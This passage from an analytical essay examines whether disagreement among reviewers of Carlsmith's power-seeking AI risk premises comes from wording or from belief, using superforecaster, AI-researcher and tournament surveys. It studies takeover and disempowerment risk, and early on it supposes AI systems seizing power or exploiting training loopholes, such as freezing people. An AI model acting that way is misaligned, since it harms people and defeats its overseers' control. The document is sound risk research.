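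Garfinkel, Carlsmith and Soares also drew different lessons from human evolution. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet people invented condoms. Soares took this as evidence that training a system towards a goal doesn't reliably make it pursue that goal. Carlsmith used the same argument in his report, but told Soares that it wasn't especially strong evidence about what happens when developers intelligently try to prevent the problem.

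Garfinkel found the analogy between evolution and AI training "only a little concerning". He argued that evolution often rewarded violence, whereas AI trainers would almost never reward murder. By high-end estimates he recalled, people who passed on their genes may have committed an average of about a quarter of a murder each. Even with that history, he noted, most people wouldn't disembowel an acquaintance to get something they cared about. He could easily imagine training an AI system to feel the same way about seizing power.

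Carlsmith agreed that this might work but saw two difficulties. A system trained not to murder people might find a loophole, such as freezing them instead. Trainers also couldn't penalise everything that looks like power-seeking, because a useful system has to do some of those things, such as acquiring new information. The three men therefore disagreed about how training shapes behaviour, and a better definition of "PS-misaligned" wouldn't settle that.

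### How much of one gap could wording explain?

We can use Kokotajlo's and Garfinkel's answers to put a rough limit on the effect of wording. If we replace Garfinkel's figure for one premise with Kokotajlo's and leave the rest of Garfinkel's answers unchanged, the share of the log gap that closes is the most we could attribute to different readings of that premise.

Alignment Difficulty is the only premise where we have a written record of either man departing from the definition. Garfinkel assumed that a system counts as PS-misaligned only above a minimum level of seriousness. Aschenbrenner's apparent assumption that a single AI system would take over doesn't affect this pair. The table starts with Alignment Difficulty and then adds the other premises that contain a disputed phrase.

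| Premises made equal | Kokotajlo's product ÷ Garfinkel's | Log gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 108 | 0% |
| Alignment Difficulty | 22 | 34% |
| Also Incentives | 19 | 37% |
| Also High-Impact Failures and Disempowerment | 3.4 | 74% |
| Also Catastrophe | 2.6 | 80% |

Even 34% is a high estimate, because it assumes that Garfinkel's minimum explains the whole difference between 15% and 75%. If he would have answered 30% under the literal definition, correcting his reading would close only 15% of the gap, or none of it if the added cases were too mild to count as high-impact failures.

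The 80% is an upper limit on how much clarifying the five premises could narrow the gap, because clarifying a phrase can't do more to bring two answers together than make them identical. A clarification could push Garfinkel's answer above Kokotajlo's and offset some of the gap on Timelines, but nothing Garfinkel wrote suggests that it would. Making the answers identical also removes every difference of belief, so the 80% includes Garfinkel's doubts about power-seeking and Kokotajlo's pessimism about how civilisation would respond. Those differences would remain however clearly Carlsmith had worded the premises.

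The ceiling doesn't cover different ideas of what an APS system is, because these also affect Timelines. If Garfinkel's narrower concept of planning lowered his 30%, wording could explain some, and in principle all, of the remaining 20% of the gap.

If both men misread a premise in the same way, the gap between their answers might not show it. Suppose they both pictured a much more powerful system than Carlsmith's definition requires. Each might then give Timelines half the probability he would have given on the correct definition, and the ratio between their answers would stay the same. Making their answers equal wouldn't reveal the misreading either.

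## What do other surveys show about the effect of wording?

A single probability for each premise can't show whether two reviewers interpreted the premise differently or disagreed about how likely it was. Some researchers have collected better evidence by randomly assigning different wordings of a question to people in a large group. Others have had people answer a question, discuss it, and then answer it again.

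### Twenty-one superforecasters

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, came closest to repeating Open Philanthropy's exercise. In September 2022, it gave a nearly identical form to 21 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting near-term events. It classed ten of them as AI experts. All 21 answered alone at first. Good Judgment then moved the questions to a platform where they could challenge one another. Other superforecasters joined in, and everyone could revise their answers in a final round in May 2023.

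| Premise | Range of individual answers | Median, working alone | Median, May 2023 | Covariance share, 19 people | Covariance share, 17 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 5–91.5% | 67.5% | 80% | 0% | 1% |
| Incentives | 20–100% | 85% | 90% | −2% | 0% |
| Alignment Difficulty | 5–100% | 50% | 58% | 3% | 15% |
| High-Impact Failures | 0.001–100% | 30% | 25% | 45% | 41% |
| Disempowerment | 0–70% | 13.5% | 5% | 33% | 32% |
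| Catastrophe | 0.1–100% | 76.5% | 40% | 21% | 11% |
| Overall estimate | 0–15% | 0.3% | 1% | | |

(The ranges leave out ambiguous answers from two people.)

The first set of covariance shares, calculated here from the first-round answers, covers the 19 people who gave a figure above zero for every premise. The second set leaves out the two people whose answers had the lowest products, because they strongly affect the results.

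The 19 products range from 0.000002% to 16%, a factor of about nine million, which is wider than the gap between Kokotajlo and Thorstad. Nearly all of this spread comes from the last three premises, which still account for more than four fifths of it when the two lowest forecasters are excluded. The incentives premise contributes nothing, although answers to it ranged from 20% to 100%. The original reviewers' answers showed much the same pattern, so evidence from two separate groups now suggests that different readings of "strong incentives" had little effect on the totals.

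On Catastrophe, nine people gave at least 95%, four gave between 50% and 78%, and the other eight gave 20% or less. If everyone had been judging the same claim with different amounts of doubt, we might expect some answers between 20% and 50%, but there were none. Some of the split could come from opposite moral views about a world run by AI, and Carlsmith thought this premise was largely a matter of philosophy and ethics. But some people may have read the premise differently from the others.

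One AI expert gave 7%, 5% and 6% for the last three premises, and 5% for the overall probability. These figures make little sense as conditional probabilities, because the expert's six answers multiply to 0.007%, about 700 times less than the stated total. They are roughly consistent if the expert was giving the unconditional probabilities of damage, disempowerment and catastrophe. Another expert gave 40%, 15% and 10%, with a total of 15%, which looks like the same mistake.

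This misreading could distort a comparison more than any of the vague words could. The first expert's product is the fifth lowest of the 19, but their stated 5% would be the third highest. Most of the original reviewers seem to have avoided the problem, since their totals matched their products. The exception could be Anonymous 2, whose limits for Disempowerment, Catastrophe and the total would also make sense as outright probabilities. This might be the misinterpretation that Carlsmith's summary mentions.

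A third AI expert answered every question twice, using two definitions of "strategic awareness". Carlsmith averaged the two sets of answers in the public spreadsheet because they were distorting the median, so the spreadsheet doesn't show how the answers differed between definitions.

Good Judgment also asked its superforecasters about AGI. In May 2023, their median probability of AGI by 2070 was 40%, compared with 80% for APS systems. Carlsmith noted that both could be right, since the definitions differ, but he wondered whether the differences justified such a large gap. A similar difference in what reviewers pictured could halve an answer to Timelines, but it would explain little of a gap of a hundredfold or more in the totals.

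The May 2023 medians may reflect more than the effect of discussion, because the group had changed and eight months had passed, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. The median for Catastrophe fell from 76.5% to 40%, but with so few answers in the middle, a few people switching sides or joining the group could have caused most of that fall.

### Changing the words at random

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that the research group AI Impacts ran in October 2023. The latest edition of the results was published two years later. The survey gave random subsets of the researchers different versions of many questions, so a large difference between the groups' answers has to come from how the versions differed.

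Some of the effects were very large. One version of the question was when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another was when all occupations would be fully automatable, defined in almost the same way. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of the first milestone by 2047 and of the second by 2116, 69 years later. Since an occupation seems to be made up of tasks, the second should arrive no later than the first, or at least soon after it.

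The difference may not come only from the words "task" and "occupation". Grace and colleagues point out that only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People who got the question about occupations had also just considered surgeons, truck drivers and other specific jobs, including one they expected to be among the last to be automated.

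The gap between the two versions of the question is about as large as the disagreement between individuals. If we pool the two versions, the middle half of people's dates runs from around 2045 to after 2120. Part of that range comes from the difference between the questions.

Forecasts also depended on whether the question asked for years or probabilities. Half of the researchers gave the number of years until a milestone would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the probability that it would be feasible within a set number of years. For the version about tasks, the 50% point was 17 years away in the first format and 34 in the second.

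Open Philanthropy asked its reviewers for the probability of APS systems by 2070, the format that produced later dates. That could have lowered everyone's answer to Timelines, but it can't explain why Wallace gave 10% and Levinstein 75%, because both answered in the same format. The comparison of tasks and occupations is more relevant. In that survey, the researchers' forecast for 2070 would be above 50% for tasks and between 10% and 50% for occupations. Two reviewers who pictured milestones this different could therefore give very different answers, even with the same expectations about AI.

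Wording had much less effect on the questions about extinction. An earlier version of the paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), gives the figures for three wordings of the question. Each asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and no respondent saw more than one.

| Cause and period | People | Median | Mean | Standard deviation |
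|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 23 points |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems, no deadline | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 26 points |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 22.2 points |

The standard deviation, which measures how far individual answers typically were from the mean, was more than 20 points for every version, while the means differed by no more than five. The choice of version accounts for about 0.6% of the total variance in the answers.

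We can't conclude that the other 99.4% reflects differences of belief, because two people who saw the same sentence could still have understood "severe disempowerment" differently. Their disagreement would count as variation within a version, along with every difference in what they expected to happen. The 0.6% measures how much these particular wording changes moved the average, so it isn't an estimate of Var(R) in the notation used earlier to separate belief from reading.

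Adding a 100-year deadline lowered the standard deviation of the answers only from 23 to 22.2 points, a difference small enough to be chance. If people had been imagining very different periods, the deadline should have brought their answers closer together, so uncertainty about the period explains little of the disagreement. None of the versions tested the effect of defining disempowerment more precisely.

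The researchers' mean and median estimates were higher for the second version, which asked about extinction caused by failing to control AI, than for extinction from AI advances in general. The first can't be more likely than the second, because failing to control AI is one way in which AI advances could cause extinction. The difference in means is larger than chance would usually produce. Naming a specific cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine.

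The same thing happened with a looser description. All participants also divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of human-level AI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The mean for the last category was 9%, below all three figures in the table. We would expect it to be higher than the figure for extinction alone, because the category seems to include other disasters too and people were told to assume that human-level AI would exist. Dividing 100% among five outcomes probably lowered it.

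These results suggest that a looser reading won't always produce a higher probability. It would if people were consistent, but new wording can also change what they think about or how they arrive at a number. If Open Philanthropy had sent its reviewers a more precise version of Alignment Difficulty, some of the change in their answers could have come from the extra detail rather than from a corrected reading. A control group that answered the original version twice wouldn't account for this effect, because its members wouldn't see the extra detail.

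Some changes of wording make little difference. People gave almost the same answers about how much priority AI safety research deserves whether or not the survey's list of examples included research on bias.

An experiment on twelve reviewers, six per version, would almost certainly have missed the 3.2-point difference between the first two versions. With the same spread of answers, the standard error of the difference between two means would be about 13 percentage points, four times as large as that difference.

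Grace and colleagues also describe a much larger effect in another survey, of college graduates. The graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked, and were much lower when it gave example odds of rare events. On a logarithmic scale, that gap is almost as wide as the full range of published estimates from Carlsmith's reviewers. Experts who are used to numbers may be less easily swayed, and the reviewers all saw the same form, so its format can't have directly caused their disagreement. But the result is a reason not to read much into the difference between 0.1% and 0.001% when someone is guessing at a remote possibility.

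### Comparing answers to different questions

Without random assignment, it is hard to tell how much of the difference between two surveys comes from the question. At a public event at Harvard, organisers asked the audience a question adapted from the first extinction question in the table above. Before the event, the mean answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) lists several likely reasons for the gap. The audience was a different population from the researchers and had chosen to attend. The organisers had also added the word "unimpeded" in brackets, people chose from ranges instead of writing a number, and more than two years had passed since the researchers' survey.

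Lists of well-known people's estimates have the same problem. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives figures from below 0.01% for Yann LeCun to 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy, and warns that "doom" can mean extinction, existential catastrophe or permanent disempowerment. Carlsmith's reviewers were all given the same definitions, so the spread in their estimates is better evidence of disagreement than the spread in a list like this.

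The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) allows a more controlled comparison because the same panel answered several precisely defined questions. AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public made the forecasts in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. For a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years, the median was 5% by 2050 if AI progress is rapid and 1% if it is slow.

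The same group's answer could fall by a factor of twelve or more when the threshold for harm rises from a serious accident to a global disaster. Moving from slow to rapid progress changes it by a factor of five if the threshold stays fixed. Hardly anyone would confuse 50 deaths with 800 million, but Garfinkel complained that the trillion-dollar threshold covers events almost as varied. A reviewer's later answers should offset most of the resulting difference.

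The panel also disagreed about when to call a catastrophe AI-related. Forecasters who attributed a large share of global risk to AI argued that it is becoming so entangled with other dangers that it's hard to imagine a major catastrophe without it. Others thought many dangers would remain largely separate. If AI helps someone design a virus, two forecasters could agree on every event that follows and still disagree about whether AI caused the disaster. Carlsmith's premises leave less room for this dispute because they count only harm from misaligned power-seeking.

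### Answering again after a discussion

Ecologists and other scientists sometimes collect expert judgments with the IDEA protocol, which stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Experts first answer privately, then see the group's answers and discuss the evidence and the meaning of the question. Afterward they answer privately again, without having to agree. Mark Burgman, who helped write the taxonomy of linguistic uncertainty described earlier, also helped develop this method.

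If the second set of answers is closer together, the discussion may have cleared up a misunderstanding. People may also have shared evidence, or moved towards the group to avoid standing out. Convergence alone doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but the direction in which individuals move can help.

For example, the high-bar reader and the sceptic both gave Incentives 40% in the earlier example, but their answers would separate if they agreed on a low bar for "strong". If most of their group had also given 40%, social pressure would keep their answers together. Clarifying a question can therefore increase disagreement within a group.

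Evidence from AI forecasting suggests that discussion doesn't bring people's views very close together. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 forecasters made predictions in several stages and were rewarded for explaining their views and persuading others. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports large disagreements and "minimal convergence of beliefs". The median forecast for the probability of AI causing human extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. One participant later wrote that barely any arguing had happened in their subgroup, so the tournament may have been a weak test of what thorough discussion could do.

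The Forecasting Research Institute followed it with a more intensive project in April and May 2023, which brought together 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and the other two were experts in relevant fields. Over eight weeks, participants read, wrote forecasts and talked to the other side. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Both groups used the same narrow definition of existential catastrophe, which covered extinction and a collapse from which humanity would never recover.

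The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.1% at the start to 0.12% at the end, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The ratio between the two medians fell from 250 to about 167, which closes only 7% of the gap on a logarithmic scale. Many participants didn't attribute even these small changes to the arguments they had heard. Both sides could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain much of the remaining disagreement.

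The sceptics and the concerned group gave much closer estimates on a broader question, which covered the next thousand years and included major falls in population and very low self-reported well-being as well as extinction. The medians were 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group. The sceptics spread their probability over the whole period, while the concerned group put most of theirs before 2100. Because this question had both a longer period and a wider set of outcomes, we can't tell how much each narrowed the gap.

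A very low estimate from one of Carlsmith's reviewers might therefore mean that the reviewer thinks AI will never take power from humans, or that they expect it to happen long after 2070. The premises stated the deadline clearly, so reviewers with either view would be reading them correctly, but their totals wouldn't show this important difference.

The institute chose the 22 participants for their opposing views, much as Open Philanthropy chose a few of its reviewers, so they are not a good guide to how much an average group of experts would disagree. But the project shows that people can still differ by more than a hundredfold after weeks of discussion using a shared definition. The 108-fold gap between Kokotajlo's and Garfinkel's products therefore doesn't by itself suggest that either of them misread the premises.
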